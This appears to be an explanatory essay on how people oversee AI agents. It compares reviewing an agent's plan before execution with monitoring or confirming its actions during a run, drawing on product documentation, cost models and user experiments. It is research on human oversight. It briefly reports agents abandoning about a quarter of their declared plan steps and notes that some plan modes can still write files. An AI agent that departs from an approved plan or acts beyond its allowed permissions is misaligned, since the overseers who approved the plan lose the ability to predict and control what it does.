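# Reviewing an AI agent's plan before it acts versus monitoring the agent while it acts

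## What plan review and live monitoring involve

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or a payment service. Its mistakes can have effects outside the conversation. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, lists deleted files, leaked secrets and unintended transfers among these effects. A person who gives an agent a task can try to catch such mistakes through plan review or live monitoring. In plan review, the person reads the agent's plan, a written statement of the steps it intends to take, and changes, approves or rejects it before execution begins. In live monitoring, the person watches the steps as they happen and can interrupt them.

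Some people both review the plan and monitor the agent, and some do neither. Which check deserves the effort depends on how many important errors each one catches and on plan adherence, the degree to which the agent's actions follow the plan it declared or the user gave it. If adherence is low, much of what the agent does differs from what the user approved. Approval also means little if the user approves everything. A check should produce calibrated trust, which means trusting a plan or a result when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong.

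### One task from request to result

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return flight from Manchester to Lisbon, out on a Friday and back on the Monday, for no more than £250. The user can step in at five points.

Settings and permissions come before the request. They determine which sites the agent may open, whether it can reach a saved payment card, and which actions it must ask about, so they also determine whether some of the later points occur. Open WebUI's *Approvals, plan mode, and review*, the documentation of a chat interface for language models, describes three settings. Under "ask", the user must approve every tool use. Under "auto", the agent reads and searches freely but must ask before it writes a file or runs a command. Under "full", nothing needs approval. Scheduled tasks always run under "full", so a user who schedules the flight search will not be asked to approve anything,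 whatever setting their chats use.

The next stage is plan review, in which the agent looks at the options and writes a plan: search two comparison sites, keep the flights that fit the dates, choose the cheapest one under £250, fill in the passenger's details, and pay. Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, has such a step. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, the user can click "Approve plan", which lets the agent work on its own within the plan's limits, or "Make changes", which rejects the plan so that the user can prompt for a better one. In the product's Cowork side panel, the agent instead asks at most one or two questions and then starts without a plan.

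During execution, the agent may pause for action confirmation, where the user approves or refuses one specific action, such as entering a passport number. Claude in Chrome asks before it enters sensitive information even when the user has approved the plan, and it does not make purchases. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives finding flights as an example task, but the tool is limited to sites that need no sign-in or payment. With either product, the user would have to buy the ticket themselves. From here on, the example assumes an agent that can pay.

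In live monitoring, the user watches the agent as it opens pages, sets dates and compares fares, and stops it if something looks wrong. In post hoc review, the user checks the result after the agent has finished, for example by reading the airline's confirmation email. How much this check helps depends on what the user can still undo. A programmer can usually roll back an agent's edits, but a user whose agent bought the wrong non-refundable ticket has lost the fare.

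Action confirmation falls between plan review and live monitoring and is easy to misclassify. It happens during execution, as monitoring does, but it is a form of approval because the user allows or rejects an action before the agent takes it. The product determines when the user makes this decision, and the user may not have seen any of the earlier steps. Someone who is monitoring gets no such prompt and has to notice the problem unaided. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a setting, "Manually approve", that brings confirmation and monitoring very close, since the agent pauses before each action and the user chooses Allow or Deny. The agent in OpenAI's browser Atlas also pauses, but for a different reason. According to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*, it stops on certain sensitive sites to make sure that the user is watching, which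 makes monitoring compulsory there.

Some studies count action confirmations as monitoring. If such a study finds that monitoring caught more errors, this may show only that people answer well when prompted with the right question, and it would be little evidence about people who merely watch. Automatic screening should also be counted separately from review by people, because it may prevent harm without anyone checking the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes one example, Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place.

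### How a plan mode works

A plan mode is a product setting that lets an agent investigate but not make changes until the user accepts its plan. The best-documented versions are in coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the agent in the code editor Cursor.

Users can press Shift+Tab to enter plan mode in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, where the agent starts by investigating. Claude Code reads files and runs shell commands to explore the project. Codex gathers context and asks clarifying questions, according to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*. Cursor's agent asks its questions before it does research, according to Cursor's *Plan Mode*. An agent that does not ask questions has to guess, and Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* presents a question tool for Google's own coding agent as a replacement for such guesses.

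The planning stage is less strictly "read-only" than the term suggests. When the programmer Armin Ronacher inspected Claude Code in December 2025, he found that the file-editing tools remained available in plan mode and that only instructions in the prompt, repeated at intervals, kept the agent from using them (Ronacher 2025, *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*). Anthropic's current documentation describes a block on edits until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions. According to OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, Codex has a separate setting, the Read-only approval mode, in which the agent neither edits files nor runs commands until the user approves a plan. xAI's *Plan Mode* states that plan mode in xAI's coding agent rejects the editing tools but leaves the shell open, so a shell command can still write to a file and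 do a little harm before the user has approved anything.

The agent then writes the plan, which in Claude Code is a plain text file with no special structure. According to the prompt that Ronacher found, the plan should be short enough to scan quickly but detailed enough to execute, and should include the paths of the critical files and only the recommended approach. The reviewer therefore doesn't see the approaches the agent rejected. Anthropic's training course *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point* tells engineers to make up for this by asking what the change could break, which step is riskiest and which options the agent decided against.

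Revision can take several rounds. A Claude Code user can choose "No, keep planning" and describe what to change, or press Ctrl+G to rewrite the plan in a text editor. Cursor users can revise the plan through chat or in the file itself. The Anthropic course recommends revising until an engineer who never saw the conversation could carry out the change from the plan alone.

When users accept a plan in Claude Code, they also choose how much confirmation the agent's later actions will need. One option approves the plan and starts auto mode, which removes routine permission requests. Another approves the plan but still requires the user to approve each edit. A study that recorded only "plan approved" would mix up these two very different levels of oversight. In Cursor, the user accepts a plan by clicking a button to build it.

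The agent then carries out the plan, but approval constrains it less than the word suggests. Ronacher found that Claude Code reads the plan file back from disk when it leaves plan mode and works from it. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar handover in the data company's coding agent, which attaches the plan file as context and marks progress on a card as each task finishes. In these designs, the model reads the plan as text, like any other instruction, and can still take other actions. Anthropic promises that Claude in Chrome will not deviate from an approved plan without asking first, but whether an agent keeps such a promise has to be measured.

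In co-planning, the user and the agent draft or revise the plan together, whereas in the simplest plan review the user can only accept or reject what the agent proposes. Research systems such as Magentic-UI and Cocoa build co-planning into their interfaces, and the editable plans of Claude Code and Cursor allow much of it. It doesn't require a plan mode. Ronacher has the agent ask him clarifying questions, answers them in an editor, and goes through several rounds on a shared file until he is satisfied. In the flight example, a co-planner might add "one suitcase, no departures before 8 a.m." while the plan is being drafted. A user who sees only the finished plan, with buttons to accept or reject it, is less likely to think of the suitcase.

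### What the user sees and can do during a run

In the terminal version of OpenAI's Codex, the user can monitor the agent live, reviewing its actions in real time and approving or rejecting steps inline. Pressing Enter while the agent works adds new instructions to the current turn, and pressing Tab saves them for the next one. OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* describes a command that lists background processes with up to three recent lines of output from each, and another that stops them all. The user cannot switch to plan mode while a task is running, so a user who dislikes the direction of the work has to either steer the agent or stop it before making a new plan.

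The desktop version can show a condensed view of the run in a sidebar, with the plan, the sources, the files produced and a summary of the task, according to OpenAI's *Codex app features*. By default, a notification appears if the agent finishes or needs approval while the app is in the background. This suits people who are doing something else, as many users who could monitor will be. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control. An experiment on monitoring therefore has to report whether participants looked and what was on the screen when they did.

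A user who notices an error still has to decide how to correct it. Cursor advises users whose agent has built the wrong thing to revert the changes, make the plan more specific and run it again, which it says is often faster than fixing the work in progress. This is a vendor's rule of thumb, and it applies only when the agent's actions can be reversed. If the agent has paid for the wrong flight, revising the plan and running it again does not undo the payment.

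### Three kinds of error

A planning error is a mistake already present in the plan, and it may be written there in plain words. If the plan reads "find an outbound flight under £250 and a return flight under £250", the agent has applied the £250 budget twice, and a user who reads the line with some care can see the mistake.

A plan can also be wrong because of an assumption it does not state. The step "choose the cheapest fare that fits the dates" contains nothing false, but it overlooks the user's suitcase. The cheapest fare does not include one, and with the bag the trip costs £290. Reading the plan more slowly helps little, because the reviewer has to think of something the plan leaves out. A question from the agent about luggage would have revealed the problem.

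An execution error arises only when the agent acts. The plan may be sound, but the agent clicks Saturday by mistake in the airline's calendar or leaves a box ticked that adds travel insurance. Chen and colleagues note that a small icon or checkbox can have disproportionately large consequences, and that a short delay between checking something and acting on it can cause a failure. For example, the fare might rise from £240 to £270 between the search and the payment, and the agent pays anyway. Departing from a sound plan is also an execution error, such as when the agent skips the second comparison site because its page loads slowly.

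Plan review cannot catch a wrong click, because the agent has not started acting. But the reviewer can add a step to the plan, such as "show me the dates and the total before paying", which requires an action confirmation later.

Errors often start at one stage and become visible at another, a distinction central to Chen and colleagues' survey. In the suitcase example, the mistake was in the plan from the beginning but first becomes visible at the checkout, when the baggage fee appears. A user who stops the agent there has caught a planning error by live monitoring. A study that sorted errors by when they were discovered would count this one as an execution error and make the plans look better than they were. Studies need to record both where each error originated and the stage at which someone found it.

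### What a fair comparison has to measure

A consequential error is one that makes the outcome wrong or does harm that is hard to undo. Booking the wrong day is consequential, and so is sending passport details to a fraudulent site, even if the ticket is correct. Searching the two comparison sites in an inefficient order is an error of a sort, but not a consequential one, because it only wastes a minute.

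Counting the errors that each check catches ignores this difference. For example, a run might have five errors that each waste time worth £2, and a sixth that buys a non-refundable £240 ticket for the wrong day. A check that catches only the five small errors saves £10, while one that catches only the ticket error saves £240. The second check prevents 24 times as much harm despite catching a fifth as many errors. Researchers can weight errors by harm instead. These weights are easy to set for money but hard for something like a leaked passport number, so researchers should set them before they know which check caught which error.

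Five quantities belong in the comparison:

- Detection: whether the user noticed the error at all, judged against a list of errors that the researchers know to be there.
- Successful correction: whether the user's response fixed the problem. Someone may see that the total is too high and reject the plan, only for the agent to return with a cheaper flight on the wrong day.
- Harm done before correction: nearly nothing in plan review, apart from what the agent does while investigating. In live monitoring it depends on how fast the user reacts and on whether the step was reversible.
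- Time spent: minutes of reading, watching and answering, including the time lost when a confirmation request waits for a user who has left the desk.
- Damage from mistaken interventions: a sound plan made worse by an edit, or a correct run broken off halfway. A user who interrupts the agent just after it has paid, and starts again, may end up with two tickets.

The value of a check is roughly the sum of *h* − *b* over all the errors that the user detects and corrects, minus the value of the time spent and the damage from mistaken interventions. Here *h* is the full harm that an error would cause, and *b* is the part already done when the correction takes effect. If the user spots the wrong day before payment, *b* is zero and the check saves the whole £240. If the user spots it a minute after payment and the airline charges £60 to change the date, the check saves £180.

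Mistaken interventions are the easiest outcome for a study's design to miss. If every plan in an experiment contains an error, a participant who rejects every plan gets a perfect score. The study has to include sound plans and correct runs, and count letting them proceed as a success.

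## What theory predicts about when a check pays

Researchers can add up the harm that a check prevented once a run is over, but a user has to decide whether to check before knowing if there is any error to find. The user must weigh the chance of catching an error, and the harm that catching it would prevent, against the time the check takes.

### The value of a check

The expected value of a check is

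*v* × *n* × (*h* − *b*) − *t*

Here *v* is the chance that the task contains an error that is visible at that point, *n* is the chance that the user notices it, and *t* is the time the check takes. The loss avoided is again *h* − *b*, the full harm minus the part already done. If a check can catch several kinds of error, the first part of the formula is a sum over those kinds. Harm and time have to be in the same unit, which here is minutes.

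Plan review has a low *v* because execution errors are not yet visible, but *b* and *t* are also low. In live monitoring, all three are usually higher, and *n* may be low. Zhu and Cai point out that an operator who sees every tool call may miss the one that matters among hundreds.

In this invented example, a task has a 20% chance of a planning error and a separate 20% chance of an execution error. Plan review takes 5 minutes and catches half the planning errors. Monitoring takes 15 minutes and catches 60% of each kind, but only after 20 minutes of work are lost.

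Suppose an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes. Plan review saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 60 = 6 minutes on average and takes 5, for a net gain of 1 minute. Monitoring catches 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 errors per task, and each catch saves 60 − 20 = 40 minutes. Monitoring therefore saves 9.6 minutes on average and takes 15, for a net loss of 5.4 minutes. The table shows the same calculation for errors that waste more time. Its last row applies if half the harms are complete before the user can react, so that half the catches save nothing. Its last column applies if monitoring still catches 60% of the planning errors that the review missed.

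| Cost of an uncaught error | Plan review | Monitoring | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | +1 | −5.4 | −6.8 |
| 300 minutes | +25 | +52.2 | +60.4 |
| 300 minutes, half the harms complete before the user can react | +25 | +18.6 | +35.2 |

With these numbers, monitoring is worth more than plan review once the loss from an uncaught error exceeds about 106 minutes. If half the harms are complete before the user can react, that threshold rises to 620 minutes. How quickly harm becomes final can therefore matter as much as its size. A second check is worth less than it would be alone because the first has already removed some of the errors. In the middle row, plan review is worth 25 minutes by itself but adds only 8.2 minutes to monitoring.

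*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) uses a similar expression in a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to AI and may check the output. Its "verification surplus" is the chance that the AI is wrong, times the chance that the worker detects the error, times the gain from redoing the task, minus the cost of checking. Extra effort detects more errors, but with diminishing returns. In the model, a very small difference in checking skill can determine whether a rational worker checks the AI's work at all. A worker who does not bear the full loss from a failure may also check less than the employer would want. An employee who approves an agent's plan without reading it may therefore be acting rationally, with an accurate view of the agent.

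### How long to keep looking

The example fixes plan review at 5 minutes, but a user can stop sooner or continue. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) borrows a rule from search theory. Under it, if a plan contains an error that has not yet been found, each further minute of looking has the same chance of finding it. A user who finds half the planning errors in the first 5 minutes would then find half of the rest in the next 5.

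When an uncaught error wastes 300 minutes, the value of plan review rises from 25 minutes to 35 with 10 minutes of reading and 37.5 with 15, then falls slightly with 20. When an error wastes 60 minutes, reading for 10 minutes turns the 1-minute gain into a 1-minute loss. The rule overestimates the value of plan review because it assumes that enough looking will find any error, even an unstated assumption like the one about the suitcase.

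Lijo also derives an error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. If an error takes 5 minutes on average to find and 10 to repair, and missing it wastes 600, the threshold is 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. It is hard to know whether an AI system is that reliable. To be 95% confident, a user would need to check 352 outputs of the same kind and find no errors.

A user loses more time by trusting the system too much than by trusting it too little. With the same numbers and a true error rate more than ten times the threshold, a user who believes the system errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes of checking per task, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once the escaped errors are counted. A user who believes it errs ten times as often as it does loses about 7 minutes.

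Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer that checked briefs drafted by another AI against company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. It also switched abruptly between checking everything and checking almost nothing, whereas the model predicts a gradual change. No people took part, so the experiment provides little evidence of how a person would read a plan.

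### What the example leaves out

The worked example assumes that the user never intervenes by mistake, successfully corrects every error they catch, and faces errors that are all equally harmful. It also assumes that reading the plan doesn't affect how well the user monitors afterwards. In practice, a user who knows the plan may spot a departure from it faster, or may monitor less carefully because the plan looked good.

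The most doubtful simplification is that a person's chance of noticing a problem stays fixed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one prompt after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. It also says that supervisors have to keep in mind the agent's goals, its plan, its present state and what it has already done. Current interfaces are not designed to help them do this. If attention declines with each approval, an extra check not only takes time but also makes later checks less effective.

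### Scheduling confirmations during a run

An agent can also pause partway through a run and ask the user to confirm its work so far. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) models when those pauses should happen.

They began by watching eight people use three agents on five tasks, including booking a trip, filling a shopping cart and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task, but after that they checked only once the agent had finished. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most participants followed the same cycle, which began with checking whether the final result was right. If it was wrong, they diagnosed the problem by going through the history from the beginning, told the agent how to correct the first wrong step, and waited while it redid the work from there. Of the 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and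 33 reached correction.

The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent listed and what it did. In one booking, the activity list gave a start date of July 4th but the screenshot showed July 9th selected, so a user who read only the list would have missed the mismatch.

The model turns this cycle into a calculation of time, under four assumptions:

- A result is clearly right or wrong.
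- The user does not know the task well, and so has to review the steps in order.
- An error spoils the steps that follow it.
- Once the user has verified a step, all earlier steps count as correct.

The first assumption excludes some ordinary tasks. In two hotel bookings, the agent chose a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and participants could not easily tell whether this was an error.

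Each step has its own probability of success. Suppose the user last verified step *i* and the next confirmation comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is then

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *T*\*(*j*) + Σ *Q*(*m*) × [*D*(*m*) + *k* + *R*(*m*) + *T*\*(*m* − 1)]

The first term, *c*, is the time to confirm step *j*. *P* is the probability that every step since *i* was correct, found by multiplying their success rates. *T*\*(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish the task after step *j*. The sum covers the runs that went wrong, and *Q*(*m*) is the probability that the first error was at step *m*. In that case, the user spends *D*(*m*) inspecting the steps up to *m* and *k* explaining the correction, the agent spends *R*(*m*) redoing the work up to *j*, and the run continues from the last correct step.

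A computer can find the best schedule with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step. The last step always ends with a confirmation. For each earlier step, the program uses the results for later steps to compare every possible next checkpoint, and stores the one with the shortest expected time. Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five steps whose success rates are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, where confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one unit of time. In their example, a user who has verified step 1 should check step 2, then step 3, and then leave the agent alone until step 5.

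The schedule depends heavily on the agent's reliability. In a simulated 16-step task, the model's schedule has a confirmation after nearly every step when each step succeeds at most 70% of the time. The number of confirmations falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% only the final one remains. Zhou and colleagues took the success rates in their experiment from 2025 agents, so the schedules they tested would have too many confirmations for a much more reliable agent.

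Two features of the model limit its use for evaluating plan review. The starting point is correct by definition, so the model never places a check before the first step and cannot represent a faulty plan. It also assumes that a user who inspects a wrong step always recognizes the error, which sets *n* to 1. In their discussion, Zhou and colleagues do suggest that agents present a plan before they start, because early errors often come from poorly communicated goals. They propose using the success rates to decide which parts of the plan most need review.

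### Testing the schedule

Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 participants, using a simulated agent whose speed and errors they controlled. The tasks were shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and the cooking game *Overcooked* (16 steps). The errors copied real failures, such as not replacing an out-of-stock item. Each participant did every type of task twice, once with confirmations at the points set by the model and once with a confirmation only at the end. The two versions had different content but an error at the same stage. A seventh run contained no error, so that participants would not expect one every time.

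Intermediate confirmation cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.70 seconds to 228.86. The reduction was 17.44% in shopping, 15.64% in *Overcooked* and 7.46% in image editing. Participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Diagnosis time fell by 17% and redo time by 22%.

Intermediate confirmation reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased the time by 4.5% when the error came late. The paired runs all contained an error, so the 13.54% saving applies to runs that go wrong. In a run without errors, each extra confirmation only adds time.

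Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate confirmation, seven preferred confirmation at the end and two had no preference. Most (77%) disagreed that the checkpoints had disrupted their work. But participants did not always judge well when to check. They expected simple tasks to need few confirmations, and many considered the shopping cart task trivial, although agents frequently failed at it.

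This is good evidence that stopping an agent partway can save time compared with checking only the result. But the experiment did not compare plan review with live monitoring, since no participant reviewed a plan and the agent chose when to pause. It also measured time, not harm. Every error could be fixed by redoing some steps, whereas Zhou and colleagues mention fees for changing a wrong flight, emails sent to the wrong person and permanently deleted files.

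The difference matters most at the end of a task. If the agent in the flight example pays in its last step, a schedule that minimizes time may put the only confirmation after the payment. The late-error result suggests that pausing just before the payment would waste a little time, but that pause could save the whole fare. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems.

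### Plans as resources for action

An approved plan helps a user predict an agent's actions only if it roughly describes what the agent will do. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman (1985) argued that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". By situated action she meant action that depends on its particular circumstances. She was writing about people and the machines of the time, when many researchers in artificial intelligence thought of a plan as something in a person's head that directs behaviour.

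Suchman's report opens by comparing two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with only a destination and steers by the wind, the waves and the stars. He can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman claimed that all purposeful action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's voyage, even when the person has a plan. People use plans to think before they act, to work out what to do when something goes wrong, and to explain afterwards what they did.

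Suchman argued that adding detail is not enough to fix a vague plan, using an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel had set his students. He asked them to write down what was said in a simple conversation and what the speakers had understood. The more precision Garfinkel demanded, the more laborious the task became, until the students gave up and called it impossible. Each explanation relied on further things that also needed explaining. Instructions have the same problem, because whoever follows them has to work out what they mean in the situation at hand. Suchman (1983) had already argued that working out what an office procedure means in a particular case is part of the work.

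Suchman therefore compared a plan to a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it. In the same way, a plan can be short because the person carrying it out can look at the circumstances. Its vagueness is useful, since nobody can know all of those circumstances in advance.

Her main evidence came from videotapes of people using a large photocopier with a computerized help system, which compared their actions with a plan for each job. In one case, two people wanted four copies of a document with several pages. The instructions on the display were to put all the originals in the document handler. The users put in only the first page, pressed Start and got four copies of it. The sensors registered no departure from the plan, so the system did not detect that they were copying one page at a time. When the users replaced the first page with the second, the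 system was still waiting for them to empty the handler and finish the job, and neither could continue.

This was a close study of a few encounters with one machine, so it cannot show how often plans fail to predict action. About twenty years later, in the second edition, *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, Suchman maintained that the argument still held. Others have replied that plans do control action and that departures from them are exceptions. Researchers can count these departures in AI agents, and *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that agents abandoned about a quarter of their stated steps.

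### What approval covers

If Suchman is right, approving a plan means approving a description that the agent still has to interpret. "Choose the cheapest fare that fits the dates" does not settle what to do if the cheapest fare has a six-hour stopover, or if the airline's site crashes. A longer plan could answer both questions, but it would take longer to read and leave others unanswered. In the formula, extra detail increases both *v* and *t*, and may lower *n* if the important line is hard to find.

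An agent sometimes serves the user better by departing from the plan, for example by switching to another site when the first one crashes. It can therefore help to approve limits, such as a maximum price or a requirement to ask before paying, as well as steps, because limits still apply in situations the plan doesn't cover.

Part of Suchman's argument no longer applies when software enforces the plan. *Soteria* (2026) describes a system that blocks any tool call the current stage of the plan does not allow. In one run, the agent tried to skip a required check before a cancellation, and the system blocked the call and listed the available actions. The plan therefore determines which tools the agent can use and in what order, so a user who approves it knows more about what the agent will do. Some designs still leave room for interpretation. In *RunAgent* (2026), software carries out a written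 plan step by step, but a language model decides how to perform each step.

Enforcement also makes the quality of the plan more important. An agent that is free to depart from a faulty plan may notice the fault and work around it, but an agent held strictly to the plan will repeat the fault every time. The help system on Suchman's photocopier had this weakness, because it followed its plan exactly and could not detect that the users' document had more than one page.

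## Experiments that compare involvement before and during execution

To find out whether plan review or monitoring catches more errors, researchers have to switch each one on and off separately while keeping the tasks the same. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment that did this with 248 participants recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific.

### A two-by-two experiment

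Participants worked with an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model. The agent wrote a numbered plan of main steps and sub-steps, then turned each main step into a single action, such as creating an alarm. The banks, airlines and other services were simulated, so no real money moved.

Everyone did the same six tasks in random order. In one group of 63 people, the agent planned and acted without their involvement. A second group of 64 was involved only during execution, a third group of 61 only during planning, and a fourth group of 60 during both.

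People involved in planning could rewrite, add, or delete steps in the agent's plan, split one step into two, and open a list of the actions available to the agent. People involved in execution saw each action before the agent took it. They could click "Proceed", give feedback and get a new proposal, or specify the action themselves. If they disliked the result, they could ask the agent to try the step again. Nobody could go back to the plan once execution had begun.

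The experiment by He and colleagues compares plan review with an intensive form of action confirmation, not with live monitoring. In the second kind of involvement, which they call "user-involved execution", the agent stopped at every step and waited for an answer.

Three of the agent's six plans were flawed and three were sound, so the study could also detect harm from changing sound plans. But all three flawed plans were for the tasks that pilot participants had rated as riskier, so the study cannot separate the effect of a flaw from the effect of perceived risk.

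### Results by task

The main measure was execution accuracy, the share of runs that ended with the correct result. Harmless extra actions, such as searching for flights twice, do not affect it.

| Task | Agent's plan | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 2. Pay a credit card debt | Flawed | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
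| 3. Book a television repair | Flawed | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 4. Set and change alarms | Sound | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| 5. Book flights to Amsterdam and back | Sound | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 6. Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Average | | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The averages do not differ significantly, so the experiment did not find that any of the four arrangements is best overall. He and colleagues chose the sample size to detect moderate effects, so they could easily have missed a real difference of a few percentage points.

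Only three effects on execution accuracy in individual tasks were significant. Involvement in planning improved accuracy in task 1 and reduced it in task 4, and involvement in execution improved it in task 6. The apparent advantage of combining both kinds of involvement in task 3 may be due to chance.

In their tests of execution involvement, He and colleagues excluded cases in which a participant's edits had made the plan worse. This can bias the comparison, because it removes people from only two of the four groups and does so based on what they did during the experiment. The exclusion probably matters little for task 6, because the two groups that could not edit plans lost nobody, and the gap between them was 0.06 to 0.23.

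A stricter measure was whether the agent's actions exactly matched a reference sequence. In task 3, involving people during execution cut the share of exact matches from 0.44 to 0.12 among those who had not edited the plan, although they got the correct result about as often. Confirming each action led to extra or failed steps that did not harm the outcome but would count as errors in a study that scored only exact matches.

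### What users could correct at each stage

In task 1, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan put both transactions into one main step. Because the software turned each main step into a single action, it dropped one transaction, and all 127 people who could not edit the plan got the wrong result. Participants in the planning groups could fix the error by splitting the step.

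Users who were confirming actions could correct the transaction on the screen but could not add the missing one. The experiment shows that involvement during execution fails when the interface offers no way to repair the plan. Task 1 is a weaker argument for plan review than it first appears, because in many current products a user could stop the agent and type that it had left out the second exchange.

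In Task 6, by contrast, the plan correctly covered the requested sights, dates, and hotel price limit. But during execution the agent had to pick one of several suggested itineraries, and it usually picked one that did not match the request. Reviewers had no error to find in the plan, whereas someone confirming the action could compare the chosen itinerary with the request and override the choice. Accuracy was 0.03 when people were involved only in planning, so any extra instructions reviewers added to the plan did not prevent the mistake.

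Together the two tasks suggest that the better stage for involvement depends on where the error lies and where the user can still correct it. Even when participants had the control they needed, most did not use it successfully. Only 10–13% of those who could edit the currency plan ended with the correct result, as did only 22–23% of those who could override the itinerary.

Approving a good plan did not ensure a correct result. Across all groups, 717 runs had a plan with the highest quality rating, and 235 of them, about a third, still gave a wrong result. In 48.9% of those failures, the agent chose the right kind of action but filled in a wrong detail. In another 48.5% it failed to produce a valid action, and in the remaining 2.6% it chose the wrong kind of action.

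### Edits that made plans worse

Of the 121 participants involved in planning, 104 edited at least one plan. They deleted steps 394 times, added steps 183 times and split steps 126 times. Yet their plans were slightly worse on average than the agent's originals.

He and colleagues graded every plan from 1 to 5. The three sound plans started at 5, but their averages fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after people edited them. This drop lowered accuracy in task 4, where the agent set the alarms correctly in 95% of runs when left alone but in only 75% when people edited the plan and then let it run. The researchers excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans, so the figures slightly understate the harm from editing.

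Some of this harm may come from the unusual plan format. Participants had to remember that each main step could contain only one action, and a sensible sentence in the wrong place could make the agent skip something. Most current coding agents read an edited plan as ordinary text and would tolerate such mistakes better. The experiment is therefore better evidence that editing can do harm than of how much harm to expect.

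Among people who had not edited the plan, action confirmation also lowered accuracy when the agent was already right, from 0.95 to 0.89 in task 4 and from 0.98 to 0.91 in task 5. These differences were not significant, but they are in the same direction as the harm from plan editing. Participants specified an action by hand 445 times, and each time they could have replaced a correct action with a wrong one.

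He and colleagues conclude that involvement in execution brings more consistent benefits than involvement in planning. The table shows only that involvement in execution by itself clearly helped in one task and did not significantly harm the final result in any other, while involvement in planning clearly helped in one task and clearly harmed another.

The two kinds of involvement may also affect each other. Plan editing lowered average accuracy from 0.54 to 0.47 when the agent then ran alone, but raised it from 0.53 to 0.56 when people also confirmed each action. People who made a plan worse may have been able to repair the consequences during execution. The averages are too close together to establish this, but the possibility is a good reason not to judge plan review only by experiments in which the user leaves after approving the plan.

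People involved in planning reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and involvement in execution also made the work more effortful. Involvement in either stage lowered participants' confidence in that stage. The group involved in neither stage was the most confident, although nearly half its results were wrong.

### Trust in the plan and trust in the result

Before execution, He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. An answer counted as calibrated if the person trusted a plan with the top grade or distrusted one with a lower grade. The average score was 0.50, the same as someone would get by trusting all six plans without reading them.

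The two groups that could not edit anything provide the clearest evidence, because everyone in them judged identical plans. In each group, between 79% and 97% of participants trusted each flawed plan. Averaged over the three tasks and both groups, participants trusted flawed and sound plans at about the same rate, 87%, so their trust provided almost no information about a plan's quality.

He et al. suspect that participants found the plans convincing because they were neatly structured. One participant wrote, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement". Reviewers who check only whether a plan looks organized will approve nearly every plan that a language model writes.

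However, the score measures agreement with the researchers' grades, which is different from predicting what the agent will achieve. The plan for task 2 had a flaw, but the agent got the right result in 78% of runs without help. A participant who trusted the plan was therefore usually right about the outcome but still counted as miscalibrated. In task 6, 81% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it. They counted as calibrated, although the agent got only 6% of the results right when it ran alone.

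Task 1 avoids this ambiguity because every result was wrong without plan editing. In the group with no involvement, 11% distrusted the plan before execution, and 48% distrusted the result afterwards. In the group that confirmed actions, distrust rose from 20% to 44%. The missing exchange was an error in the plan from the start, but it was easier to recognize in the result than in the written plan. None of the people who confirmed actions managed to correct it.

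More involvement did not improve people's judgment of the results either. The groups' average calibrated trust in execution outcomes ranged from 0.64 to 0.66, with no significant differences. People who were more inclined to trust automation in general, or had more experience with automatic assistants, were slightly worse at telling right results from wrong ones.

### When finding errors is the user's job

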